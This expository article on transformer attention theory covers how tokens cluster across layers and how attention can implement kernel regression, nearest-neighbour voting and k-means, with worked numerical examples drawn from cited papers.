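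When all tokens make equal angles, this changes the final approach from exponential to polynomial. In the Post-LN model, the gap between 1 and the common dot product ρ shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ near collapse, as before. With Pre-LN, the attention output is by then almost parallel to the token and has length close to 1, so r grows roughly like t. The gap then obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}(1 - \rho) \approx -\frac{2}{t}(1 - \rho)$$

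and shrinks like 1/t². After 10 units of time, $e^{-2t}$ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, while 1/t² is still 0.01. Rigollet reports that the tokens collapse to one cluster under every normalisation scheme of this family, so Pre-LN postpones the loss of distinctions between tokens without preventing it.

### Long prompts

A longer prompt makes attention more diffuse, because each token's own score competes with more and more others. Some long-context models, including Qwen, compensate by raising β with the logarithm of the prompt length. In the equal-angle model with β = γ log n, a token's own term in the softmax is $n^{\gamma}$, and the other tokens together contribute about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The two are equal when γ = 1 + γρ, which gives the threshold

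$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

As n goes to infinity with γ below the threshold, each token spreads its attention over all the others, so every output is the same average and the cosine between any two outputs is 1. Above the threshold, each token attends only to itself and the cosine stays at ρ.

Exactly at the threshold, half of each token's weight is on itself and half is on the average m of the others. Two outputs $\tfrac12(x_i + m)$ and $\tfrac12(x_j + m)$ have dot product ρ, because all four dot products between their parts equal ρ. Each output has squared length (1 + 3ρ)/4, so the cosine between them is 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ).

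For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 2 and the cosine at the threshold is 0.8. With 10,000 tokens, the formulas give nearly the limiting values:

| γ | β | Weight on itself | Cosine between two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 1% | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 99% | 0.505 |

The theorem concerns the attention output alone. A residual connection adds the old token to that output, which weakens the effect. If the two have equal weight, then below the threshold the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in one layer instead of to 1. The threshold also rises with the similarity of the tokens, from 1 for tokens at right angles to 10 for ρ = 0.9, so tokens that have moved close together need much sharper attention to stay distinct.

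### Value matrices and "leader" tokens

The eigenvectors of the value matrix V are the directions that V only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues are the stretching factors. Together they determine whether tokens without normalisation gather at the corners of a polytope, as they do when V is the identity, or on parallel planes. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski and colleagues also treat a mixed case where several eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue. The tokens then form a polytope in those directions and spread over linear subspaces in the remaining directions.

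These clusters need not merge, even if V is the identity, because the tokens grow like $e^t$ and their dot products like $e^{2t}$. The effective sharpness therefore increases without limit, and attention between different corners becomes negligible before the tokens can meet. Real models normalise tokens before comparing them, so their scores cannot grow in this way.

For tokens on a line, with a positive query-key product and positive V, the same paper proves that the attention weights converge to zeros and ones for almost every starting arrangement. Each token ends up attending only to one of two "leaders", the leftmost or the rightmost token. This happens because the attention score is proportional to the product of the two tokens' positions, so a token at a positive position scores highest with the rightmost token, and a token at a negative position with the leftmost. Geshkovski and colleagues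 relate this to attention patterns that Vaswani and colleagues showed in a trained transformer. The proof covers only one dimension, though simulations suggest similar behaviour in higher dimensions.

When V is minus the identity, tokens without normalisation shrink to the origin. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to a wider class of matrices. It also shows that the tokens diverge to infinity if V has only positive eigenvalues and all tokens start on one side of a suitable plane through the origin. In the paper's simulations, the diverging tokens formed a few groups, and the tokens within each group shared a direction.

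### Causal masks

Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so V alone determines where it goes. If V has a single largest eigenvalue, the first token converges to the corresponding eigenvector ξ or to −ξ. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved in 2024 that if V is the identity, all tokens converge to the first one, whatever the query and key matrices are. They conjectured that if V has distinct positive eigenvalues, every token converges to ξ or −ξ, which would allow two permanent clusters.

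*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proved part of this conjecture. The matrices may change from layer to layer, but V must be symmetric with fixed eigenvectors, and its largest eigenvalue must stay positive in the limit. The query-key product must not mix ξ with other directions, and its scores along the other directions may exceed those along ξ only by a limited amount. Under these assumptions, if all earlier tokens converge to ±ξ, the next token repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to ±ξ, except on one exceptional path. This is weaker than convergence, since the token might move away in between. In simulations with 200 layers and up to 128 dimensions, the tokens gathered at two opposite points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models are unlikely to satisfy their assumptions exactly.

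Without the limit on the scores, the conjecture is false. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* gives a counterexample with two tokens in a plane. V multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, so the first token settles at (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Suppose it is at (1, 0). The second token can then rest at (−0.8, 0.6), where it gives one third of its attention to the first token and two thirds to itself. Its attention output is

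$$\tfrac13(8, 0) + \tfrac23(-6.4, 1.8) = (-1.6, 1.2) = 2\,(-0.8, 0.6)$$

The output points in the token's own direction, so the token does not turn. The position is also stable. If the token moves towards (−1, 0), it attends less to itself and the first token pulls it back. If it moves the other way, it attends more to itself and V pushes it back towards (−1, 0). Of 20,000 simulated random starts, 38% ended in such an arrangement.

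The paper also finds the exact condition for score matrices that multiply the first coordinates of two tokens by a ≥ 0 and the second by b before adding the products. A stable position away from ±ξ exists for some V if and only if

$$b - a > \frac{1 + a}{2}$$

The difference must therefore exceed one half, and the ratio of the two eigenvalues of V must lie in a certain range. In the counterexample, a is 0 and b is about 1.93. A second construction keeps three tokens permanently in three directions, each at least 90 degrees from the others. In simulations of that system, 20% of random starts ended in three distinct directions and the rest in a single cluster.

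These traps depend on V having a single largest eigenvalue. Adding a third dimension that V also multiplies by 8 lets the trapped token escape, and the resting position becomes a saddle. In general, if several dimensions share the largest eigenvalue, every resting arrangement except a single cluster is unstable. The paper proves that the tokens converge to one cluster from almost every start if there are no more tokens than dimensions sharing the largest eigenvalue, or if all but one dimension share it.

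### Very many tokens, and noise

*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* studies the limit in which the number of tokens n and the dimension d grow together. Tokens do not attend to themselves, so each cluster needs at least two members. The scores are cosines multiplied by the sharpness, which here is β√d. The overlap gap Δ is 1 minus a cluster's largest cosine with another cluster. If β√d Δ grows faster than log n, attention between clusters vanishes in the limit, by the same competition that sets the threshold for long prompts. Any arrangement with a fixed positive gap, from a few large clusters to many tiny ones, is then a locally stable resting state.

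For a finite number of tokens, the clusters still drift together. With n = d, their lifetime grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\eta n}\,e^{\beta\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}$$

where η is the step size per layer, which the simulations set to 0.3. Taking the formula at face value with β = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the lifetime is about 29,000 layers for 1,024 tokens and 64 billion for 4,096. Whether the clusters are permanent thus depends on the order of the limits. If the number of layers goes to infinity first, any finite set of tokens can merge; if the number of tokens does, the clusters stay apart.

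The same paper reports simulations from unstructured random starts, which the theorem on separated groups does not cover. With diffuse attention, the tokens collapsed into a nearly uniform state. At intermediate sharpness, one large cluster coexisted with many tiny ones, and at high sharpness only tiny clusters remained.

A random disturbance can also break up a cluster. Suppose each token moves away from the common direction by a random amount of size s. The part of the dot product that all pairs share cancels in the softmax, leaving an effective sharpness proportional to βs². When βs² is small, the tokens average out their differences and reunite. In simulations with 4,096 tokens, larger values split the cluster into many small ones.

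Persistent noise acts differently because it keeps pushing every token at random. For tokens on a circle with β = 0, Rigollet describes a sharp transition that depends on κ, which measures the strength of attraction relative to the noise. If κ is at most 2, the only stationary distribution is an even spread, so no cluster lasts. If κ is above 2, there are also stationary distributions in which the tokens concentrate around one direction. For positive β, the effect of noise on metastable clusters is largely an open problem.

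### Feed-forward networks and positions

Feed-forward networks do not necessarily prevent collapse. Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, studied attention combined with a feed-forward network in the limit of infinitely many tokens. They assume that the network has the same weights in every layer and a symmetry that ensures the whole system still climbs or descends a single energy. When tokens attract one another, the arrangement with the highest energy is still a single point, and the feed-forward network only determines where it lies. When tokens repel one another, attention alone would spread them evenly, but the feed-forward network typically makes the stationary arrangements consist of separate points. In a stable arrangement on a circle with large β, a group of such points narrower than $1/(2\sqrt{\beta})$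 can hold at most about 57% of the tokens.

Information about position has a stronger effect. Many language models use rotary encoding, which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before comparing them. Two tokens at different positions then match best when their original vectors point in different directions, so that the rotated vectors coincide. *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables* (Imaizumi, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arrangement of highest energy can therefore be spread along a circle, with one point for each position. The model has identical layers and omits the softmax denominator. The proof does not show that tokens reach this arrangement from a typical start.

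### Which clusters are permanent

| Setting | Separate clusters |
|---|---|
| Identity matrices, separated groups, finite number of tokens (Geshkovski and colleagues) | Long-lived, with a lifetime exponential in β |
| Causal mask, V with a single largest eigenvalue and suitable scores (*Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*) | Permanent, even for two or three tokens |
| No normalisation, V equal to the identity (Geshkovski and colleagues) | Permanent after rescaling |
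| Tokens and dimensions growing together, no attention to oneself (*Clustered Attractor Manifolds*) | Permanent only in the infinite limit, otherwise long-lived |

Of these results, only the one on causal masks gives permanent clusters for a finite number of normalised tokens. It requires matrices that treat some directions differently from others, which excludes the identity matrix, and the proof covers one attention head with the same weights in every layer. In a model with a fixed number of layers, clusters that last through all of them are permanent in practice.

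## Proofs that attention can predict from the nearest examples

A real attention layer can compare one set of vectors and average another, which the simplified attention of the sphere model cannot do. If the queries and keys carry inputs and the values carry labels, a single layer can predict the label of a test input from the demonstrations most similar to it.

### Attention as kernel regression

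The proofs use synthetic prompts in which each demonstration is one token, made up of an input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$. The test input $x$ has a zero where the label would be. Suppose $Q$ and $K$ keep the input and drop the label, while $V$ keeps only the label. If the test token attends only to the $n$ demonstrations, the layer outputs

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x\rangle}\, y_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_j, x\rangle}}$$

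This is kernel regression, also called the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, with an exponential kernel. For inputs of length 1, the kernel is equivalent to a Gaussian with bandwidth $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, by the same identity that links attention to mean shift. Mean shift uses the weights to move the points, whereas here the weights combine the points' labels.

Take three demonstrations at angles of 20°, 60° and 100° from the test input, with labels 1, 0 and 0. Their dot products with the test input are 0.94, 0.50 and −0.17.

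| β | Weight at 20° | Weight at 60° | Weight at 100° | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.0002 | below 10⁻⁹ | above 0.999 |

At β = 0 the prediction is the plain average of the labels, and at β = 20 it is almost exactly the label of the nearest neighbour. As β increases, the prediction crosses one half at about β = 0.96, where it switches from agreeing with the majority of the three labels to agreeing with the nearest neighbour's label.

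The standard scaling of attention scores does not by itself produce neighbour search. Santos and colleagues point out that, for queries and keys of length 1 with $d$ entries, it corresponds to a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$. With 64 entries, the bandwidth is 2.8, more than the diameter of the sphere. At that bandwidth, the example would give 0.36, barely different from the plain average. To predict from near neighbours, a layer must learn queries and keys with lengths much greater than 1.

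If the keys differ in length, attention may not favour the nearest demonstration. Doubling the length of the key at 60° raises its dot product with the test input to 1.0, which is more than the 0.94 for the key at 20°. This is why the proofs place all inputs on a sphere, or on an ellipsoid that a change of coordinates turns into a sphere.

The same formula can also be interpreted as one step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a function that is zero everywhere and using a kernel to spread each correction to nearby inputs. With step size η, the result is $\eta\sum_i k(x_i, x)\,y_i$, which becomes kernel regression when $\eta = 1/\sum_j k(x_j, x)$. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes softmax attention as a kernel gradient step whose learning rate depends on where the test input lies relative to the demonstrations. For a single layer, "kernel regression" and "one step of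 gradient descent" can therefore describe the same calculation, in which case no experiment on the layer's outputs could distinguish them.

Other papers prove that complete transformers can perform this calculation. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) constructs a transformer that implements kernel regression exactly. It also plots attention scores against a Gaussian kernel for prompts of 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations and finds a strong correlation. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) leaves the weights random. If the attention matrices satisfy a rank condition, a prompt with vectors chosen for the purpose makes the network approximate kernel regression on any fixed set of labelled points. The result therefore concerns what prompts can do in principle. None of these constructions determines which sharpness a model would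 learn.

### How training sets the width of the window

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, worked out which sharpness is best for a given family of tasks. Each task has its own random function $f$, which labels random points on a sphere, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². No function changes by more than $L$ (the Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance. One attention layer receives $n$ demonstrations and predicts the value of $f$ at a test input. Training minimises the squared error averaged over all tasks.

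The value matrix is fixed so that it selects the labels, and the only matrix left to learn is $M$, the product of the key and query matrices. If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, the best $M$ is a multiple of the identity, by symmetry. Any other matrix would centre the attention for some test inputs on a different point of the sphere, where the function values are less informative. Training then sets only one number, the sharpness β.

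The best value balances two errors. Attention with sharpness β averages over a window of radius about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. Within that window the function differs from its value at the test input by at most about $L/\sqrt{\beta}$, so the squared error from using distant labels is about $L^2/\beta$. The second error comes from noise. In the estimates of Collins and colleagues, the window contains about $n\beta^{-d/2}$ demonstrations, and averaging $m$ noisy labels leaves a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The total is roughly

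$$\frac{L^2}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2\beta^{d/2}}{n}$$

A larger β reduces the first term and increases the second. Up to constants, they are equal at

$$\beta \approx \left(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2/(d+2)}$$

The best window is therefore narrower when the functions are steeper or there are more demonstrations, and wider when the labels are noisier. If every function is constant, distant labels are as good as near ones, so the best β is zero. Only the nearest label is useful when the function jumps from one demonstration to the next.

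The theorem is less precise than this estimate. For functions with one slope on one side of a plane and another on the other side, it places the best β between constant multiples of $(nL^2/\sigma^2)^{1/(d+2)}$ and $(nL^2/\sigma^2)^{2/(d+2)}$. In five dimensions, making the functions twice as steep raises these bounds by 22% and 49%, while a tenfold increase in the standard deviation of the noise lowers them by factors of 1.9 and 3.7. The theorem requires noise that is neither too small nor too large. It describes the minimum of the training loss but doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches it.

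In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, gradient-based training behaved as predicted. The size of $M$, which plays the role of β, grew larger for steeper functions. It grew faster with more demonstrations and more slowly with noisier labels. All three effects also appeared with cosine functions, and the steepness effect also appeared with unevenly spread inputs.

A layer tuned this way should transfer to any new task about as steep as those in training, whatever its shape. Collins and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for every such task, and lower bounds for tasks steeper or flatter than those in training. In their tests, layers trained on straight-line, two-slope or cosine functions with $L = 1$ did about equally well on all three kinds. On cosine functions with $L = 1$, a layer trained on straight-line functions of the same steepness did far better than layers trained on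 cosines ten times steeper or flatter.

Training can also shape the window. Collins and colleagues prove that when the labels are linear functions of a few input directions, the same ones in every task, the best $M$ ignores all other directions. Two inputs then count as neighbours if they agree along the directions that affect the label. The proof covers only noise-free labels or prompts with two demonstrations, and it restricts $M$ to symmetric matrices of limited size. In experiments with 50 slightly noisy demonstrations and ten dimensions, two of which affected the label, softmax attention found the relevant directions for linear, quadratic and cosine functions. Classical kernel regression cannot learn these directions because its distance measure is fixed.

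### Why linear attention cannot narrow its window

Many theoretical papers replace softmax attention with linear attention, which drops the exponential and uses the dot products themselves as weights. In the three-demonstration example, the weights become 0.94, 0.50 and −0.17. Multiplying the queries by 20 multiplies all three weights by 20, so the nearest demonstration's weight doesn't grow relative to the others.

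For tasks with two-slope functions, Collins and colleagues prove that the error of a single linear layer is at least a constant times $L^2$, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. In the formula, the prediction for given demonstrations is a linear function of the test input, so it changes sign when the test input moves to the opposite point of the sphere. The target functions include a random constant between $-L$ and $L$ that does not change sign. The layer cannot represent this constant, which alone adds $L^2/3$ to the average squared error. Adding a fixed entry to every input would let the layer represent the constant, but not the kink between the two slopes.

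The advantage of softmax depends on the task and the size of the network. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) finds that, with normally distributed inputs and unlimited demonstrations, a softmax head and a suitably normalised linear head make the same predictions. Softmax's exponential weights shift the mean of a normal distribution by an amount linear in the query, so the nonlinearity disappears in the average.

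If the two errors balance as in the estimate above, the total error shrinks like $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, the best possible rate for Lipschitz functions. Collins and colleagues guarantee only half that exponent for their trained layer. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) proves that trained transformers reach the full rate. Its proof uses linear attention in networks whose number of parameters grows like $\log n$, so larger networks can also compensate for using linear attention. Even the best rate is slow when the inputs have many dimensions. With five-dimensional inputs, halving the error takes about 11 times as many demonstrations.

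### Training a layer to copy the nearest label

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, studied training by gradient descent. Their prompts contain $N$ random points on a sphere. The labels can be random signs, +1 or −1, independent of the points' positions. The correct answer for the test input is defined as the label of the nearest point. In the terms of Collins and colleagues, this is the extreme case of a target that jumps between neighbouring demonstrations and has no noise, so the best window is as narrow as possible.

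The layer has one complication that the formula for kernel regression leaves out, because the test token also attends to itself. Its dot product with itself is 1, the highest possible, and its label entry is 0. In the three-demonstration example, including the test token lowers the prediction from 0.90 to 0.41 at β = 5, and from above 0.999 to 0.23 at β = 20. Sharper attention thus makes the prediction worse. To avoid this, Li and colleagues give each token an extra entry, which is 1 for the test token and 0 for demonstrations. The layer can then learn a penalty $s$ on the test token's score:

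$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x\rangle}\, y_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta\langle x_j, x\rangle} + e^{\beta - s}}$$

The value matrix stays fixed, and a single matrix $W$ replaces the product of the query and key matrices. Training starts with every entry of $W$ at zero except the one for the penalty, which starts at a large value. Gradient descent then provably brings the training loss to zero if this starting value is large enough and the prompt has at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}\log d$ demonstrations.

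This is not obvious, because the loss is non-convex and gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches the minimum. Symmetry simplifies the problem, since rotating all inputs together changes neither their distances nor the correct answer. The part of $W$ that compares inputs therefore remains a multiple of the identity throughout training, and all other entries except the penalty stay at zero. This reduces the $(d+2)^2$ entries of $W$ to two numbers, β and $s$.

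The labels drop out as well. Different labels are uncorrelated, so their cross terms average to zero. If $a_i$ is the attention weight on demonstration $i$ and $i^*$ is the nearest one, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1 - a_{i^*})^2 + \sum_{i \neq i^*} a_i^2\Big]$$

It is zero only if all attention is on the nearest demonstration. Li and colleagues show that β and $s - \beta$ both grow without bound, so all attention goes to the nearest demonstration in the limit. The penalty $s$ stays larger than the sharpness β because β stops rising when it gets too close to $s$. Both β and $s - \beta$ grow slowly, with lower bounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps.

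The trained layer also works on prompts unlike those in training. The new inputs must lie on the sphere and the labels must be bounded, but inputs and labels may depend on one another in any way. The error depends on how much closer the query is, in squared distance, to the nearest demonstration than to any demonstration with a different label. In the three-demonstration example, the squared distances are 0.12 and 1.0, so this gap is 0.88. If the gap never falls below some positive value, the difference from nearest-neighbour prediction shrinks as a power of the number of training steps. For whole-number labels, the layer's rounded predictions eventually match the nearest-neighbour predictions exactly.

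Li and colleagues also trained layers from random starting weights on small batches, which the theorem does not cover. They used prompts of 16, 32 or 64 demonstrations in 8 or 16 dimensions. The layers still converged to nearest-neighbour prediction, but more slowly with longer prompts and higher dimensions. On test prompts drawn from a different distribution, with a gap of at least 0.1, the error fell much faster than the training loss because the training prompts included near-ties.

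### Why one layer cannot take a vote of three

A majority vote among several neighbours is harder to reproduce. Suppose the earlier example gains two more demonstrations, at 120° and 140°, both with label 1. The three nearest labels are still 1, 0 and 0, so the vote is 0. Kernel regression, however, predicts more than one half at every β ≥ 0, because the nearest demonstration dominates when β is high and the two distant ones add enough weight to label 1 when β is low. No value of β gives the three nearest neighbours equal weight and the rest none.

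*One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that other matrices do not help. For every odd K ≥ 3 and at least K + 2 demonstrations, every single-head softmax layer gets the vote wrong on some prompt. The theorem holds even if all distances to the test input differ by at least a fixed amount, so near-ties do not explain the failure.

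The proof is short for K = 3. With labels of +1 and −1, the vote is the sign of the sum of the three nearest labels. The softmax denominator is always positive, so only the numerator affects the sign of the output. On a suitable family of inputs, the numerator has the form

$$A + \sum_{i} b_i\, y_i$$

where $A$ does not depend on the labels and $b_i$ depends only on demonstration $i$'s own distance and position in the prompt. A correct vote for all possible labels imposes two conditions:

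- If two of the three nearest labels disagree, the third decides the vote. Its $b$ must therefore exceed the combined size of the $b$'s of all demonstrations outside the nearest three, since their labels might all oppose it.
- If two of the three nearest labels agree, they win the vote. Any two of the three $b$'s must therefore add up to more than the third.

Suppose there are five demonstrations, of which $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the nearest to the test input, in that order. By the second condition, $b_v + b_w > b_u$. If these three stay where they are and the other two move closer to the test input than $u$, the nearest three include $u$ but not $v$ or $w$, so the first condition requires $b_u > b_v + b_w$. The distances of $u$, $v$ and $w$ haven't changed, so $b_u$, $b_v$ and $b_w$ haven't either, and the two inequalities contradict each other.

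This argument depends on the softmax. Santos and colleagues show that a different rule, which gives equal weight to the K highest scores and zero to all others, is exactly K-nearest-neighbour averaging, so it would take the vote in one step.

### Select, add the label, mask out

With softmax attention, the same layer can compute the vote if it runs several times. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model generates intermediate steps and uses them as input before it answers. Wu and Cao use a simplified version in which each step is a vector instead of words. The layer produces K − 1 intermediate steps, appending each one to the prompt before it runs again, and then produces the final answer.

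Each token carries a position code, a vector orthogonal to every other token's code, so that the layer can keep track of the neighbours it has already counted. A demonstration is $(x_i, y_i, p_i)$, and the test token is $(x, 0, p_{\text{test}})$. The value matrix copies labels and position codes but not inputs. The attention score between two tokens is β times the dot product of their inputs minus 2β times the dot product of their position codes.

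Each run then does three things:

1. Select: the last token puts nearly all its attention on the closest demonstration that it has not yet used.
2. Add the label: the residual connection adds that demonstration's label to a running total.
3. Mask out: the residual connection also adds the demonstration's position code, so that its score is 2β lower from then on.

A penalty of 2β is enough because the dot product of two inputs lies between −1 and 1, so subtracting 2 pushes any used demonstration below every unused one. The penalty also keeps the layer from attending to the test token and the intermediate tokens, because they share position codes with the last token.

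For the five demonstrations above, with labels +1, −1, −1, +1 and +1 in order of distance, the scores divided by β are as follows:

| Token | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°, label +1 | **0.94** | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| 60°, label −1 | 0.50 | **0.50** | −1.50 |
| 100°, label −1 | −0.17 | −0.17 | **−0.17** |
| 120°, label +1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 140°, label +1 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
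| Test token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| First intermediate token | – | −3 | −3 |
| Second intermediate token | – | – | −5 |
| Running total after the run | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The bold entries mark the selected demonstrations. The final total is −1, so the vote is negative, which is correct. These totals are exact only for infinitely sharp attention, but at β = 20 the result is already about −0.997. Wu and Cao prove that a finite β is enough for all prompts whose distances differ by at least a fixed amount, as long as the vote is not tied.

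### Learning the procedure from its first step

Wu and Cao also prove that gradient descent finds these weights. The training target covers only the first run and consists of the nearest demonstration's label and the sum of that demonstration's position code and the test token's. With the value matrix fixed and all other weights starting at zero, the loss converges to zero, and the position penalty approaches twice the sharpness. The theorem of Li and colleagues needs a large initial penalty on the test token, but here training produces one.

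The ratio of 2 comes from the difference between the test token's score and the nearest demonstration's. Before the penalty, the test token's score is higher by β times 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is always less than 2β. If the penalty is below 2β, the test token can still score higher on prompts where even the nearest demonstration is far away, so training raises the penalty further. Once the penalty is above 2β, training barely increases it, while β continues to grow. After learning to select, add and mask out once, the layer can repeat the procedure for any K up to the number of demonstrations.

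In experiments, Wu and Cao compared this layer with models that had to output the vote directly. They trained a separate direct model for each K, on prompts with 40 demonstrations in ten dimensions, and tried adding heads and layers.

| Model | K = 3, with steps | K = 3, direct | K = 5, with steps | K = 5, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head, one layer | 99.8% | 74.7% | 98.3% | 68.8% |
| One head, two layers | 99.1% | 74.7% | 92.8% | 69.2% |
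| Four heads, one layer | 99.7% | 75.1% | 98.2% | 68.5% |

The direct models appear to have learned to copy the nearest label. With random labels, the nearest one differs from the majority of three only if both of the others differ from it, which happens a quarter of the time. Copying it would therefore be right 75% of the time for K = 3, and 68.75% for K = 5. The same models scored at least 97.9% on nearest-neighbour prediction without being trained on it. The impossibility proof does not cover models with two layers or four heads, so these might be able to represent the vote, but they did not learn it in 10,000 training steps.

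Wu and Cao describe these experiments as qualitative checks. The detailed version of their theorem requires at least $100\sqrt{d}$ demonstrations, or 317 in ten dimensions, but the runs used far fewer. The runs also used random starting weights and small batches. In another experiment, the value matrix was trained too, and it still ended up close to the one in the proof.

### From single layers to language models

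Replacing the query and key matrices with one matrix does not change what a single layer can compute, since only their product affects the scores. But it changes the path of gradient descent, so the convergence proofs do not automatically carry over to separate matrices. The assumption about position codes is more restrictive, because Wu and Cao's codes need one entry for each token. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would require vectors with more than 10,000 entries for position alone.

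The prompt format in the single-layer proofs is a larger departure from ordinary text, because each example is already one vector with its label attached. In the film-review prompt, the words of a review and its label are separate tokens, so earlier layers have to gather each review into one vector and attach its label before attention can look up a label by comparing reviews.

Additional layers also change the inputs that later layers compare, and Collins and colleagues give this as their reason for analysing only one layer. If attention has already moved the demonstrations towards one another, the distances between them are no longer those in the original prompt. The attention weights may then also depend on the labels. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) derives a rule of this kind from small trained models. Under this rule, demonstrations with the same label move towards one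 another even if their inputs are far apart.

Most importantly, the training tasks in these proofs reward neighbour search. Li and colleagues, and Wu and Cao, use the nearest-neighbour rule to compute the correct answers, and Collins and colleagues let the layer learn only a similarity measure. The theorems therefore show that attention can learn to predict from near neighbours when that is the right solution. A language model is trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, and whether it learns anything similar has to be tested by experiment. Such experiments include the comparison of GPT-J, a pretrained language model, with kernel regression, and the tests on small models where kernel regression fitted poorly.

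## Transformers built or trained to run clustering algorithms

In a clustering task, the model must sort the points in its prompt into groups. None of these points has a label, whereas every demonstration has one in the proofs about neighbour search. The model can output a list of assignments or a set of group centres, so the tokens need not move together as they do in token clustering. The groups can also help a model label a test input if points in the same group tend to share a label.

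Some researchers choose a transformer's weights by hand, which shows that the architecture can express a clustering algorithm. Others train a transformer on clustering problems and examine what it learns. Still others give clustering problems to a language model that was not trained for clustering.

### One layer as one round of k-means

The k-means procedure, also called Lloyd's algorithm, alternates between assignment and averaging steps. In *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms*, Clarkson, Horesh and colleagues (2026) chose a transformer's weights so that each layer performs exactly one round of these steps.

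Their k-means transformer has an encoder, which processes the points, and a decoder, which processes the centres. The token for a point contains its d coordinates and k further entries for its assignment. These entries start at zero and later hold the code of the point's cluster, which is 1 in that cluster's entry and 0 elsewhere. The token for a centre contains its coordinates and its own code, which never changes. If $y_i$ is the assignment of point $x_i$, and $e_j$ is the code of centre $c_j$, one layer computes

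$$y_i \leftarrow y_i + e_{\text{nearest}(i)} - y_i, \qquad c_j \leftarrow c_j + \text{mean}\{x_i : y_i = e_j\} - c_j$$

In each update, the residual connection supplies the old value, and two attention operations supply the other terms:

1. Assign: each point attends to the centres, with minus the squared distance as the score. Infinitely sharp attention puts all the weight on the nearest centre, whose code is the value.
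2. Erase the assignment: each point attends to all points, with the same kind of score. The closest match is the point itself, at distance zero, and the value is minus its old assignment.
3. Average: each centre attends to the points by comparing codes. The score is 1 for points in its cluster and 0 for the rest. Tied points share the weight equally, so the output is the average of the cluster.
4. Erase the centre: each centre attends to the centres by code, matches only itself, and receives minus its old coordinates.

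Without the erasing steps, each layer would add the new value to the old one.

Take four points on a line, at 0, 2, 7 and 9, with centre A at 0 and centre B at 2. The first layer computes the following:

| Point | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | New assignment | Weight from A | Weight from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 |
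| 7 | 49 | 25 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 81 | 49 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 |

Centre A stays at 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and centre B moves to 2 + 6 − 2 = 6. The k-means objective, the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres, falls from 74 to 14. In the second layer, the point at 2 is now closer to A, so its assignment becomes (0, 1) + (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). The centres then move to 1 and 8, the objective falls to 4, and further layers change nothing. The points stay fixed throughout, whereas mean shift moves them.

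The construction matches Lloyd's algorithm exactly only when attention is infinitely sharp. At β = 1, even with correct assignments, each point outside cluster A would get 17% of A's attention, and the average for A would be 3.1 instead of 0. At β = 10,000, Clarkson and colleagues found no difference from Lloyd's algorithm over ten layers, with 10,000 points and five clusters. The construction also needs every cluster to keep at least one point, because the centre of an empty cluster would score 0 with every point and move to the average of the whole data set.

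Standard transformers compare tokens by dot products instead of distances. To allow for this, Clarkson and colleagues add each token's squared length and a constant to its vector. The query and key matrices can then arrange the entries so that

$$\big\langle (x, \|x\|^2, -\tfrac12),\ (c, -\tfrac12, \|c\|^2)\big\rangle = \langle x, c\rangle - \tfrac12\|x\|^2 - \tfrac12\|c\|^2 = -\tfrac12\|x - c\|^2$$

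A feed-forward network recomputes the squared length of each centre after it moves.

### What training finds instead

Clarkson and colleagues also trained a single layer of this kind from random weights, with β = 1. Each training problem had 512 points in 32 dimensions, drawn from a random mixture of normal distributions, and ten of the points served as starting centres. The training loss was a smoothed version of the k-means objective, so training required no labels.

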